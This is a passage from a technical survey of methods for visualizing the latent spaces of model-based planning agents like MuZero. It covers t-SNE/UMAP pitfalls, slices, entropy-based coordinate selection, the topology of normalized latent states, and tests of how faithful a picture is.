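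Many users still draw conclusions that defenders of t-SNE and UMAP would reject. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis, of which 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Authors often used either method to judge distances between clusters. In 44 percent of the papers, they gave no reason for their choice of method. The problem is not limited to neighbor maps, since about half the uses of PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all distances, were also unsuitable for the task.

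### Trustworthiness, continuity and the readings that survive

Two standard scores measure how well a picture preserves neighbors. Trustworthiness falls when states that are far apart in the latent space appear as neighbors in the picture. For the k nearest dots around each dot, it is

$$T(k)=1-\frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\big(r(i,j)-k\big).$$

Here $U_k(i)$ is the set of false neighbors of state i, whose dots are among the k nearest to dot i even though the states themselves are not among the k nearest to state i in the latent space. The rank of state j by latent distance from state i is r(i, j). Trustworthiness falls when a projection puts distant states on top of each other. Continuity swaps the roles of the picture and the latent space, so it falls when true neighbors end up far apart in the picture, as happens when a projection tears a sheet.

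Trustworthiness and continuity can both be close to 1 even when a plot badly misrepresents some neighborhoods. Suppose n = 1,000 and k = 10. If one of each point's 10 nearest neighbors in the plot is really its 300th nearest in latent space, trustworthiness is still 0.97. If a tear affects only 20 states and moves five of each state's true neighbors to about rank 500 in the plot, continuity is 0.995. Both scores use only ranks, so they also cannot detect the exaggerated clusters that Bergam and colleagues construct, which leave the order of all distances unchanged.

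Scores for individual dots are better at locating a tear. Liu and colleagues compute a perturbation score by shifting one latent state slightly in both directions along each of the first three principal components and recording how far its dot would move. On the Swiss roll, high scores marked the line along which t-SNE had torn the sheet. They also measured the correlation between distances to nearby points in the picture and the original distances. For two sets of mouse cell data, the median correlations at the best perplexity they reported were only 0.56 and 0.42, so distances are approximate even within a neighborhood.

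Jeon and colleagues conclude from earlier user studies and benchmarks that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding a point's neighbors, clusters and outliers, but not for judging distances, class separation or cluster density. Bergam and colleagues' results conflict with this on outliers, perhaps partly because the tasks differed. The user studies tested whether people could distinguish outliers from cluster members, while Bergam and colleagues tested whether the plot preserves how far away an outlier is. It is safer to judge whether an unrolled latent state is an outlier by its distance to the nearest encoded state in all L dimensions.

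In a t-SNE or UMAP plot of a planning agent's latent states, a viewer can look for groups of similar states, provided that the groups also appear in the full latent space. The color of each dot shows the exact value or policy that the model's prediction function f returns, because f receives the whole latent state. A viewer can also count how often the agent moves from one group to another. If the viewer defines the groups in the full latent space, this count does not depend on where t-SNE or UMAP puts the dots.

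## What does a slice show, and does choosing it by entropy help?

A slice shows only some latent states and leaves them in their original positions, whereas projections and neighbor maps fit many states into one picture by giving them new positions. To make a slice, a researcher varies one or two coordinates, holds the others fixed, and plots the network's output for each combination.

Consider again the value function V(z) = −50(z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + z₄²) and the latent states A = (0, 1, 0.2, 0.4) and B = (0, 1, 0.8, 0.4), which share a dot in a plot of the first two coordinates. Fixing the last two coordinates at 0.2 and 0.4 gives the slice

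$$V(z_1,z_2,0.2,0.4)=-50\,(z_1^2+z_2^2)-10.$$

At (0, 1) this slice shows −60, the exact value of A. B does not appear because it lies on a parallel slice where every value is 30 lower. A slice shows the correct color for one latent state from each fibre, whereas a projection uses a single color for the whole fibre. Slices don't have to follow the coordinate axes. For any latent state z\* and any two directions u and w, one can plot V(z\* + αu + βw) against α and β.

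The same method works for the policy and the predicted reward, but not for transitions. In the earlier example, accelerating right takes A to (0, 1, 0.3, 0.4), which is outside the slice. An arrow can show this step only if the researcher projects the new latent state back onto the slice, which can again put different successors at the same point.

### Values where the agent never goes

A flat slice through four dimensions is a surface, and so is the sheet of encoded states in the MountainCar agents. Two surfaces in four dimensions usually meet only at isolated points, as two curves in a plane do. In the slice above, MuZero's rescaling allows only the points (0, 1) and (1, 0), because every latent state must have one coordinate at 0 and another at 1. The prediction function f still returns a number at every other point, and the plot colors those points just as smoothly. Training never corrected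 these outputs, so they need not correspond to any situation in the game.

He and colleagues found that MuZero's predictions are less accurate for unfamiliar behavior. They also ran a search that gave all actions equal prior weight and estimated the value of each leaf by random play inside the model. With the learned model, this search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, even though each search started from a situation the agent had encountered. Most points on an arbitrary slice don't correspond to any situation, so we have even less reason to trust the values at those points.

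### Slices with thickness

Hardly any visited states lie exactly on a given plane, so statisticians give a slice some thickness. In the slice tour of Laa and colleagues, a plane rotates smoothly through the data while the display highlights the points near it. For a plane through the centre of the data with perpendicular unit directions a₁ and a₂, the distance of a point x is

$$d(x)=\lVert x-(x\cdot a_1)a_1-(x\cdot a_2)a_2\rVert,$$

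and the display highlights the point if d(x) is less than a chosen thickness h. This distance is the length of the part that an orthogonal projection discards. Two highlighted points that share a dot can therefore be at most 2h apart in the full space.

The tour exposed the structures that projections had hidden in the earlier ball, pollen and wine examples. Slices through the centre of a solid ball showed filled discs, while slices through the centre of a hollow one showed rings. But slices can also hide structure. In the wine example, one group vanished from the slice because it lay at the outer edge of the space.

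Thin slices soon run out of points as the number of dimensions grows. If latent states filled a ball of radius R evenly, the share of them inside a central slice would be

$$\frac12\Big(\frac hR\Big)^{L-2}\Big(L-(L-2)\frac{h^2}{R^2}\Big).$$

With h at a tenth of R, the slice contains 2 percent of the points for L = 4 but only 4 in a million for L = 8. The slice tour compensates by making slices thicker in higher dimensions. By default, h is 0.1 for a ball of radius 1 in three dimensions and 0.46 in five. The same rule applied to the 9,216 dimensions of DeepMind's Atari agent would give an h above 0.999, so the slice would contain nearly every point and be no better than a projection.

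The angle of the slice also matters. Laa, Aumann and colleagues (2022), in *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours*, compared two classifiers that identify penguin species from four body measurements. In one thin slice through the centre, the regions for two of the species overlapped. Rotating the slice to include bill depth removed most of the overlap and showed that the two classifiers had quite different borders between Chinstrap and Gentoo penguins.

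A program can also search for a good angle. Laa, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Hole or Grain?*, divide the picture into bins and compare the share of points in each bin inside the slice, $s_k$, with the share outside it, $c_k$. To find holes, the program rotates the plane to maximize

$$I=\sum_k [c_k-s_k]_{>\varepsilon},$$

where the subscript means that differences below ε count as zero. In two four-dimensional test sets, one central slice clearly revealed hollow regions and another gave no hint of them. Applied to an agent, this search would find unusual patterns in where the latent states lie, which may have nothing to do with their values.

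### Slices near visited states

To show what a model does in real situations, a slice should be placed where the data are. In *Interactive slice visualization for exploring machine learning models*, Hurley, O'Connell and Domijan (2021) warn that arbitrary choices of the section point (the values of the fixed coordinates) mostly give empty slices in high dimensions. Their software, condvis2, draws the model's output on the slice and overlays nearby observations. It fades each observation according to its distance d from the section point, using the score max(0, 1 − d/σ), so observations further away than σ disappear.

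In one comparison, each method chose 30 section points in data sets with 2,000 rows and 15 variables. For decathlon results, choosing observations at random made an average of 8.2 observations visible per slice, while using the centres of k-means clusters raised the average to 23.3. For house sales in Ames, Iowa, the average rose from 16.0 to 33.6. In simulated data with independent variables, even the clustering methods showed fewer than two observations per slice, so the approach depends on data that cluster.

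If the latent states lie on a curved sheet, the average of a group can lie off the sheet, just as the centre of a ring lies off the ring. K-medoids clustering avoids this by representing each group with one of its actual members, and it did almost as well on the decathlon data, with 22.4 observations per slice. A slice through a real latent state can still leave the sheet a short distance from that state. One remedy is to fade the colored surface with distance from the nearest visited state, measured in all L dimensions.

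In MountainCar, one can instead use a curved slice that follows the sheet by varying the car's position and velocity, running the encoder h on each combination, and plotting V(h(o)). De Vries and colleagues in effect did this when they colored the grid of true states by value. The plot shows only encoder outputs and leaves out unrolled latent states.

A single slice can mislead even in a well-populated region. Hurley and colleagues fitted a model to daily bicycle rentals and plotted its predictions against temperature and humidity. In the slice for spring 2011, humidity had a negligible effect, but in the slice for autumn 2012, high humidity reduced rentals. Averaging over all the data would hide this dependence on season and year. Their software can also take slices at the observations that the model predicts worst. For a planning agent, one could similarly centre slices on the latent states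 whose predicted value was furthest from the return the agent then received.

### Choosing coordinates by their entropy

With L = 8, there are 28 pairs of coordinates to choose from. One could rank them by entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is and is zero when one outcome is certain. No established method for planning models seems to be called "entropy-based slicing". *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts work on visual analysis into toolkits, latent space visualization and inspection, and has no category for it. But one can build such a procedure from familiar parts by computing the entropy of either the coordinates or the policy.

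The version for coordinates has four steps.

1. Encode many situations and record the latent states.
2. Divide the range of each coordinate into bins, for example eight of equal width, and compute the share $p_k$ of latent states in each bin.
3. Compute each coordinate's entropy in bits, $H=-\sum_k p_k\log_2 p_k$.
4. Use the one or two coordinates with the highest entropy as the axes, fix the others at their most common values, and plot V.

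A reasonable argument for choosing a slice by entropy is that a low-entropy coordinate is close to one value most of the time, so fixing it there keeps the slice close to most visited states. However, this method does not use the function that the slice is supposed to display.

Suppose a latent space has two independent coordinates, written $z_A$ and $z_B$ to distinguish them from the latent states A and B. The first is spread evenly over the eight bins and has no effect on the value. The second is 1 in 10 percent of latent states and 0 in the rest, and V = 10·$z_B$. Their entropies are

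$$H(z_A)=\log_2 8=3\text{ bits},\qquad H(z_B)=-0.1\log_2 0.1-0.9\log_2 0.9\approx0.47\text{ bits}.$$

A one-dimensional slice chosen by entropy varies $z_A$ and fixes $z_B$ at 0, so it shows a flat line at V = 0. The line is correct for the 90 percent of latent states that lie on the slice and wrong by 10 for the rest. A viewer would conclude that the value function is constant, although varying $z_B$ instead would have shown the whole function. In MountainCar, a coordinate that encodes whether the car has just enough speed to clear the hill might behave like $z_B$.

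Hurley and colleagues describe a similar risk for data sets with too many variables to display. They recommend hiding the less important variables and fixing them at their initial values, but warn that if the user selects the important ones carelessly, the displayed fit will not represent the observations drawn on top of it.

Entropy also depends on how the network scales a coordinate. If $z_A$ is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and we cube it, half of the latent states fall into the first of the eight bins, and the entropy drops from 3 to 2.35 bits, even though an agent relabelled to use the cubed coordinate would make exactly the same predictions. Bins with equal numbers of latent states would remove this dependence, but every continuous coordinate would then have the same 3 bits, so entropy could not rank them. Adding more bins of equal width favors continuous coordinates, since 16 bins raise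 the entropy of $z_A$ to 4 bits and leave that of $z_B$ at 0.47. In MuZero, the rescaling piles up values at 0 and 1, which lowers the measured entropy for a reason unrelated to the task.

Ranking coordinates one at a time also ignores redundancy. If a third coordinate were an exact copy of $z_A$, it would also score 3 bits, and the two copies would become the axes of a two-dimensional slice. Visited states would occupy only 8 of the slice's 64 cells, those on the diagonal, and the other 56 would show combinations the agent never produces. Choosing the pair with the highest joint entropy would solve this case, because $z_A$ and its copy together still have 3 bits, while $z_A$ and $z_B$ have 3.47. But if there were another irrelevant, independent coordinate with 3 bits, this method would also leave out $z_B$.

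### Choosing coordinates by their effect

A better ranking uses the mutual information between each coordinate and V, which measures how much knowing the coordinate reduces uncertainty about V. It is zero for $z_A$ and 0.47 bits for $z_B$, the full entropy of V. But this ranking can miss coordinates that matter only in combination. Suppose V is 10 when exactly one of two independent coin-flip coordinates is 1, and 0 otherwise. Neither coordinate alone gives any information about V, although together they determine it.

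Another approach replaces one coordinate of each latent state with that coordinate's value from another visited state chosen at random, and records the average squared change in V. The score is 0 for $z_A$ and 18 for $z_B$, whose value changes in 18 percent of replacements, altering V by 10 each time. Both coin-flip coordinates score 50, so this measure identifies them too. However, replacing one coordinate can create a latent state that the agent never produces, especially if the coordinates are redundant. Active subspaces instead rank directions by the slope of V at visited states.

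### Choosing states by the entropy of the policy

The other version of entropy-based slicing keeps the same coordinates and selects latent states by the policy's entropy, either to display them or to use them as section points. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, selected states this way, though not for slices or planning models. They wanted to show people the few situations in which the choice of action is important by the agent's own estimate. For example, a self-driving car on an empty road can speed up or slow down slightly without much consequence, but it has to brake if the vehicle in front stops suddenly. By one of their definitions, a state is critical if the policy's entropy there is below a threshold.

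Huang and colleagues' reading of entropy relied on training their agents with Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards an agent for acting as randomly as it can while still achieving a high return. The agent therefore learns to act randomly where the choice of action makes little difference. They note that ordinary training can lead to nearly deterministic policies, for which every state would look critical. MuZero's loss doesn't reward randomness, so low entropy is weaker evidence that the choice matters.

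The entropy of MuZero's search policy also depends on a temperature setting, T. The agent raises each action's visit count to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to add up to 1. If 11 simulations visit the three MountainCar actions 6, 3 and 2 times, the entropy is 1.4 bits at T = 1 and 0.4 bits at T = 0.25. If a state counts as critical when its entropy is below 1 bit, the same visit counts make this state critical at T = 0.25 but not at T = 1.

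Huang and colleagues interpret high entropy as a sign that the action matters little, while *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) interprets a widely spread choice of actions as uncertainty, which may mean that the agent needs help or more training. Both interpretations can be right. An agent might give each of three actions a probability of one third because all three lead to the flag equally fast, or because it has never encountered the situation. The entropy is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits, in either case, so a slice or map colored by entropy cannot show which reason applies.

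Comparing action values helps to some extent. Huang and colleagues' other definition calls a state critical if the best action's value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold. For action values of −34, −90 and −90, the gap is about 37, while for −60, −60 and −61 it is about 0.3. They found this definition more reliable because a policy can exploit quirks of the environment to raise its entropy. For example, if the environment clips extreme actions to a limit, an agent can vary its output without changing what it does. But the agent also estimates the action values, so in a situation its network has never seen, it may wrongly predict that all actions are equally good.

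Detecting unfamiliar states requires a separate measurement. *IxDRL* (2023), a toolkit for analyzing agents, compares the predictions of several learned models and treats disagreement as a sign that part of the environment is unfamiliar. Standard MuZero has only one dynamics function, so this check would require training additional ones. The distance from a latent state to the nearest visited one is an indicator that takes less compute.

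Showing people critical states can affect how they judge an agent, at least when the agent makes an obvious error. Huang and colleagues tested this with 72 participants using the video game Pong. Participants who saw the agent take a wrong action in a critical state trusted it significantly less than those who saw only correct actions. Leaving out a critical state or including an unimportant one did not significantly reduce trust. The researchers assembled the sets of states by hand, so they tested how people interpret critical states, not whether low entropy finds the right ones.

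### Random slices that hide a saddle

Choosing directions at random avoids having to rank coordinates, but research on loss landscapes shows that the resulting pictures can be very misleading. A loss landscape is a network's training error as a function of its weights, and researchers often plot it on a plane through the trained weights. These plots are slices because each one shows the true loss on a plane, although *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions* (Böttcher and Wheeler, 2022) calls them projections.

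They examined saddle points, where the function is level but curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and its eigenvalues κ₁, …, κ_N are the curvatures along them. The curvature along a unit vector u is Σκ_i u_i², where u_i is the component of u along the i-th eigenvector. For a random direction, each u_i² is 1/N on average, so the expected curvature is the average of all N eigenvalues.

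Suppose a function of 100 variables has 90 curvatures of +1 and 10 of −2. Along a random direction, the expected curvature is

$$\frac{90\cdot 1+10\cdot(-2)}{100}=0.7 .$$

The function falls along ten perpendicular directions, twice as steeply as it rises along the others, yet only about 4 in 100,000 random directions curve downwards. A random slice will therefore almost certainly look like the bottom of a bowl. If the function were V, a viewer would wrongly conclude that any small change to this latent state raises its value.

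Böttcher and Wheeler tested 10,000 random planes on a function with 1,000 upward-curving directions and somewhat fewer downward-curving ones. Only about 0.5 percent of the planes showed the saddle. When a function had equal numbers of both, about 75 percent did, so random slices miss saddles most often when one kind of direction outnumbers the other. In two trained image classifiers, ResNet-56 and DenseNet-121, random slices showed an apparent minimum, while slices along the eigenvectors with the largest and smallest eigenvalues showed a saddle. In DenseNet-121, moving a short way along the downward-curving direction reduced the training loss by more than a factor of ten.

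The same arithmetic applies to any smooth function, but its effect depends on the number of dimensions. With L = 4 and curvatures of +1, +1, +1 and −1, 18 percent of random directions curve downwards, so a few random slices would probably show the saddle. In the 9,216 dimensions of the Atari agent's latent space, random slices could easily miss one. They would also miss most of what the agent does. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) gives the expected cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions as roughly √(2/(πn)), which is 0.008 for n = 9,216, so a step by the agent in a fixed direction would barely change its position along a randomly chosen axis.

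Slicing along Hessian directions takes the function into account, but it can exaggerate the function's curvature because it shows the most extreme curvatures at a single point. The function may behave quite differently along the many directions between those extremes. Hessian directions may also lead straight away from the visited states. To reduce that risk in a planning agent, one can find the principal components of the visited latent states around z\*, keep those with appreciable variance, and compute the Hessian of V only within the subspace they span. The slice then follows the strongest curvature among the directions in which the agent's latent states actually vary near z\*.

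## Can a four-dimensional latent space be drawn without loss?

Whether a picture loses information depends on which latent states it has to show, and MuZero restricts these with a single formula. The encoder h and the dynamics function g both finish by rescaling their raw output s:

$$z=\frac{s-\min(s)}{\max(s)-\min(s)}$$

Here min(s) and max(s) are the smallest and largest entries of s. Schrittwieser and colleagues added this min-max normalization to improve learning and keep latent states in the same range as the action codes. The formula alone determines which latent states are possible, so one can derive the shape of the latent space without examining a trained agent. When L = 4, the shape is simple enough to try every kind of picture on it.

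### A surface made of twelve squares

The formula turns the smallest entry into 0 and the largest into 1. The raw outputs (2, 6, 2.8, 3.6) and (12, 32, 16, 20) both become state A = (0, 1, 0.2, 0.4), because the formula removes any common shift and any common positive factor. This leaves two of the raw output's four degrees of freedom.

There are four choices for the entry that is 0 and then three for the entry that is 1. The other two entries can take any values from 0 to 1, so each of the twelve choices gives a square. A and B = (0, 1, 0.8, 0.4) lie on the same square, the one where the first entry is 0 and the second is 1. If the third entry falls to 0, the state reaches an edge of this square. On the other side of the edge, the third entry stays at 0 and the first can rise.

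Each edge has one free entry and three entries fixed at 0 or 1, with both values present, so there are 4 × 6 = 24 edges. The corners are the 14 lists of four entries, each 0 or 1, other than (0, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). Exactly two squares meet at every edge, so the surface is closed. The number of corners minus edges plus squares is 14 − 24 + 12 = 2, as it is for any surface that can be inflated into a sphere.

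De Vries and colleagues noticed that the normalization forces one entry to 0 and another to 1, and suspected that this reduces the effective degrees of freedom. But they also wrote that MuZero can in theory predict any point whose four entries lie between 0 and 1. The normalization rules out points such as (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has no 0 or 1. They describe a trained agent as occupying the full latent space, but it can have filled at most the surface made up of points with both a 0 and a 1 among their entries.

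The surface also explains part of what their pictures show. Each square is flat, so a sheet of encoded states can bend only where it crosses an edge or a corner. It crosses an edge when a different raw entry becomes the smallest or the largest, which need not correspond to any event in MountainCar, so a bend is weak evidence about the task. With L = 4, the unrolled trajectories that left the sheet must have stayed on the surface and moved to parts of it that the encoder did not use.

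### Three dimensions are enough

A linear projection to three dimensions can show the whole surface without merging any two states if it discards the direction (1, 1, 1, 1). If two states z and z′ project to the same point, then z′ = z + t(1, 1, 1, 1) for some number t. Both states have a smallest entry of 0, so t = 0 and z′ = z.

The projection subtracts the average of all four entries from each entry. Subtracting the smallest entry of the result from every entry then recovers the latent state. For A, the average is 0.4, so the projected vector is (−0.4, 0.6, −0.2, 0), and subtracting −0.4 from every entry gives A again. The projected vector's four entries add up to zero, so three coordinates describe it. Suitable perpendicular axes are (1, 1, −1, −1)/2, (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, −1, 1)/2.

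In the picture, the squares become twelve identical diamonds that form a rhombic dodecahedron. This solid also appears in tropical geometry, a branch of mathematics that replaces addition with the minimum or maximum, and multiplication with addition. *Tropical balls, geodesics and honeycomb* (Rosenmann, 2026) defines the tropical length of a vector as its largest entry minus its smallest. A normalized latent state always has tropical length 1. *Tropical bisectors and Voronoi diagrams* (Criado, Joswig and Santos, 2019) describes the set of all vectors with tropical length at most 1 as the projection of a cube along its main diagonal. For vectors with four entries, this projection is a rhombic dodecahedron.

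Every latent state has its own point on this solid, so the picture meets the fibre criterion for every function of the latent state. One can color the surface by V or by the policy and draw an exact arrow for each action. Distances in the picture are between 71 and 100 percent of the true distances, because the difference between two latent states always makes an angle of at least 45° with the discarded diagonal. The states (0, 0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 1) reach the lower limit, since they are √2 apart in the latent space and 1 apart in the picture.

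### Unsafe directions in three dimensions

Discarding a single coordinate also gives a three-dimensional linear picture, but it collapses whole segments to single points. Without the third coordinate, every state (0, 1, s, 0.4) maps to (0, 1, 0.4). Under the earlier value function V(z) = −50(z₁² + z₂² + z₃² + z₄²), the values along this segment range from −58 to −108. A and B, with values −60 and −90, appear at the same point.

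The surface would look like an ordinary cube, because six of its twelve squares become the cube's faces and the other six shrink to edges. A viewer could not tell from the picture that any squares were missing.

If the agent's latent states covered the surface evenly, PCA with three components would discard the safe diagonal, because the variance along it would be 1/24, compared with 5/24 along each of the three perpendicular directions. The three components would keep 15/16 of the variance, or about 94 percent. De Vries and Voskuil report a similar figure for trained agents, about 90 percent, but PCA could have discarded a different direction in those agents.

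Now suppose that the fourth entry is always 0.45 or 0.55, independently of the others, while the first three are a 0, a 1 and a number spread evenly between them, with every order equally likely. The fourth entry has a variance of 0.0025, while the smallest variance of the first three in any direction is 0.028. PCA therefore discards the fourth entry. The picture keeps 99.6 percent of the variance but puts (0, 1, 0.2, 0.45) and (0, 1, 0.2, 0.55) on the same dot.

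With L = 4, a researcher can check for this problem by looking at the signs of the discarded component's four entries. If all four have the same sign, no two latent states merge in the picture, because moving along that direction from one latent state raises every entry above 0 or lowers every entry below 1, and so never reaches another latent state. If two entries are positive and two are negative, some possible states always merge. For example, discarding (1, 1, −1, −1) merges (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5) with (0.5, 1, 0.5, 0).

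### A flat picture shows the front and back together

Suppose we draw the space in two dimensions by projecting it onto the axes (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 and (1, −1, 1, −1)/2. The states (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0) both project to the origin, although they are 2 apart, the largest distance possible on the surface.

Such overlaps occur almost everywhere in the picture, which is the shadow of the rhombic dodecahedron, a filled square with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). Each point inside the square is the image of two states, one on the front of the solid and one on the back. For example, A and C = (0.6, 0.8, 0, 1) both land at (0.2, −0.6). V is −60 at A and −100 at C, so a color for the midpoint, −80, would be wrong by 20 steps for each.

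### Why a non-linear map cannot avoid overlap

A continuous non-linear map to the plane would also merge some states, because the Borsuk–Ulam theorem implies that any continuous map from a sphere to a plane sends some pair of opposite points to the same place. For example, at any moment, some pair of opposite points on the Earth has the same temperature and air pressure, assuming both vary continuously.

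The one-dimensional version is easy to prove. For a continuous function on a circle, the difference between its value at a point x and its value at the opposite point changes sign as x moves halfway round, so the difference must be zero somewhere on the way. The two-dimensional version needs more topology.

Subtracting every entry of a latent state z from 1 gives 1 − z. This swaps the 0 and the 1, so 1 − z is also a possible latent state, and it lies opposite z on the rhombic dodecahedron. Pushing the surface outwards onto a sphere makes z and 1 − z opposite points of the sphere. By the theorem, every continuous picture of the whole surface in the plane must put some z and its opposite 1 − z at the same point.

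These two states are at least √2 apart, because two of their entries differ by exactly 1. *On fiber diameters of continuous maps* (2015) uses the same theorem to show that, when a continuous map reduces the dimension of an unbounded space, points that share an image can be arbitrarily far apart. In MuZero's latent space with L = 4, the normalization limits the distance to 2.

The theorem applies to PCA and to an autoencoder's encoder if its layers are continuous. But a picture can still show a single function V faithfully by using V as one of its axes.

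### Overlap or tearing

A picture that keeps every z apart from 1 − z must tear the surface somewhere, placing some neighboring states far apart. To calculate how large the tear must be, suppose the two dots in each pair are at least one unit apart, and draw an arrow from the dot for 1 − z to the dot for z. Swapping the two states reverses the arrow, so the arrows' directions map the surface to a circle and send opposite states to opposite directions.

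No continuous map does this, and *The Gromov-Hausdorff distance between spheres* (2021) uses a theorem by Dubins and Schwarz that sets a minimum size for the break. For maps to a circle, the minimum is 120°. The surface therefore contains arbitrarily close latent states whose arrows point essentially 120° apart. Two such arrows differ by at least √3, or about 1.73 units. Each arrow depends on the positions of two dots, so at least one dot must jump by at least half that amount, about 0.87 units. A picture that separates all the opposite pairs widely must therefore have at least one large tear.

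t-SNE can tear the surface because it places a finite list of states and need not follow a continuous map. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, it broke apart data that would have fitted on the page intact. If an agent's latent states cover the whole closed surface densely, some break is unavoidable in any flat picture without overlap.

*Dimensionality Reduction for Data Visualization* compares the two errors to those of a search engine. Overlap produces false positives (false neighbors), which lower a picture's trustworthiness, and tearing produces misses (lost neighbors), which lower its continuity. Once the user decides how much weight to give each error, choosing the picture becomes a well-defined optimization problem. For a planning agent, the weights depend on what the viewer wants to learn. Someone reading the value of a region should prefer tearing, because overlap mixes values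 from unrelated states. Some overlap may be preferable for following an imagined trajectory, because a tear can make one ordinary step look like a jump across the picture.

### Twelve slices that show everything

Most slices through this latent space contain almost no states the agent could produce. Fixing the last two entries at 0.5 leaves only (0, 1) and (1, 0) attainable, as in the earlier slice at 0.2 and 0.4. If the last two entries are 0 and 0.5, one of the free entries has to be 1, so the attainable states form two sides of the square.

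Fixing one entry at 0 and another at 1 makes the whole square attainable. On the slice with the first entry at 0 and the second at 1, the value function is

$$V(0,1,z_3,z_4)=-50\,(1+z_3^2+z_4^2),$$

and both A and B appear with their correct values. A slice chosen by entropy might happen to be of this kind, since the normalization makes 0 and 1 common values, but it could equally fix both entries at 0 and show only two attainable sides.

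Fixing one entry at 0 and another at 1 gives twelve slices, which together contain every possible latent state. Drawn as square panels, they show the whole latent space on a flat page with no overlap and with exact distances inside each panel. However, this drawing cuts the space along all 24 edges where the squares meet.

Every successor lies on one of the panels, so the panels can also show transitions, which a single slice cannot. In the earlier example, accelerating right moves A a short distance within its panel, to (0, 1, 0.3, 0.4), and moves B to (0.6, 1, 0, 0.4), which is on the panel where the second entry is 1 and the third is 0.

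### When the agent uses only part of the surface

The Borsuk–Ulam argument applies only if the picture has to show the whole surface, but a trained agent may use only part of it. If the agent never enters some patch, however small, the rest of the surface can be mapped continuously to the plane without merging any states. One can deform the surface into a sphere and project it onto a plane from a point in the unused patch, as in a stereographic map of the Earth. This map is non-linear, and if the patch is small, it greatly stretches the region around it.

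A linear projection to the plane needs a much larger gap. If the agent visits everything except a small patch, the front and back still overlap in any linear projection. The projection described above works if the agent stays on the four squares that meet at the corner (1, 0, 0, 1). On each of these squares, the first or fourth entry is 1 and the second or third is 0.

In MountainCar, a continuous encoder that gives every combination of position and velocity its own latent state cannot cover the whole surface, because it turns the rectangle of situations into a sheet with a boundary, and a sphere has no boundary. A flat map with position and velocity as its axes can show such an encoder's states faithfully, without any reduction method. The unrolled latent states may fill some or all of the rest of the surface. A researcher can check this by recording which entry is 0 and which is 1 in each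 latent state that the search produces. If one of the twelve combinations never occurs, a continuous flat map can show all the recorded states without overlap.

### Eight dimensions

With L = 8, the normalization still removes only two degrees of freedom, so the possible latent states form a six-dimensional version of the sphere. Criado and colleagues give formulas for the number of its pieces and corners.

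| | L = 4 | L = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Free entries in a latent state | 2 | 6 |
| Pieces of the surface | 12 squares | 56 six-dimensional cubes |
| Corners | 14 | 254 |
| Dimensions needed to show all of it continuously without overlap | 3 | 7 |
| Variance kept by three components if the states cover it evenly | 94% | 40% |
| Distance between z and 1 − z | 1.41 to 2 | 1.41 to 2.83 |

When L = 8, discarding the direction (1, 1, …, 1) is still safe, by the same two-line proof, but it leaves seven dimensions. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, every continuous map to six or fewer dimensions sends some z and 1 − z to the same point. A three-dimensional PCA picture of the whole surface therefore always has overlaps, whichever directions it keeps. Slices can no longer show the whole surface either, because fixing one entry at 0 and another at 1 leaves six free, and no finite set of flat panels can cover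 a six-dimensional cube.

The overlaps also involve far more than pairs of states. *Metric Thickenings, Borsuk-Ulam Theorems, and Orbitopes* (2019) cites Mikhail Gromov's generalization, the "waist of the sphere" theorem, which covers maps to fewer dimensions than the sphere has. For any continuous map from a round six-dimensional sphere to three dimensions, the theorem guarantees a fibre (a set of points sent to the same place) at least as large as a three-dimensional equator, measured by the volume of the region around it. MuZero's surface is an angular version of that sphere, so the exact sizes differ, but a single dot can still represent a three-dimensional family of latent states. Applied to the whole latent state of DeepMind's Atari agent, the formula leaves 9,214 of its 9,216 dimensions.

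## How can a reading of a latent space be tested?

A viewer who reads a value or a successor state off a picture is making a prediction about the agent, which a researcher can check against what the networks compute. The researcher can measure how well the displayed coordinates predict the value, how far unrolled states lie from the displayed plane, and how the planner behaves when it receives only the information the picture retains. These measurements compare the picture with the learned model and not with the environment, so an accurate picture will still show wrong values if the learned value function is wrong.

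### Predicting values from the displayed coordinates

The exact criterion, that V is constant on each fibre, rarely holds, so one measures how nearly it holds. The researcher records several thousand latent states, uses some of them to fit a function W that predicts V from the picture coordinates p(z), and scores W on the others:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\big(V(z_i)-W(p(z_i))\big)^2}{\sum_i\big(V(z_i)-\bar V\big)^2}$$

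Here V̄ is the average value of the held-out states. A score of 1 means the picture coordinates predict every value exactly, and 0 means they do no better than predicting V̄ for every state. With enough data and a flexible W, 1 − R² approaches the share of the variance of V that lies within fibres, which no coloring can show. For V = 5·z₂ and the four latent states used earlier to illustrate PCA, the first principal component scores 0 and the second scores 1.

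W should work roughly as a viewer does, for instance by averaging the values of the ten nearest dots. A straight-line fit can miss a pattern that a viewer would easily see. If V depends on the square of a displayed coordinate that is spread evenly around zero, the best straight line is flat and scores 0. The held-out states should come from episodes not used for fitting, because consecutive latent states are often nearly identical. If one is in the fitting set and the next is in the test set, even a lookup table scores well.

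A useful baseline is the score of a random projection with the same number of dimensions. Jang and Ryoo (2026), in *Latent Projection for Latent Planning*, report this comparison for LeWorldModel. This world model trains by predicting its own latent states, which have 192 numbers each, and, like LeJEPA, pushes them towards a standard Gaussian. Jang and Ryoo ranked directions by how predictably the latent state changes along them, kept the first k, and fitted a linear function from the state's coordinates along these directions to the true positions and angles in each task. They fitted the function on 10,000 frames and scored it on another 10,000 from separate episodes. The table gives the average R² for three of their six tasks: moving between two rooms (TwoRoom), pushing a T-shaped block (PushT) and moving a cube with a robot arm (Cube).

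| | k = 2 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom, chosen directions | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| TwoRoom, random directions | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
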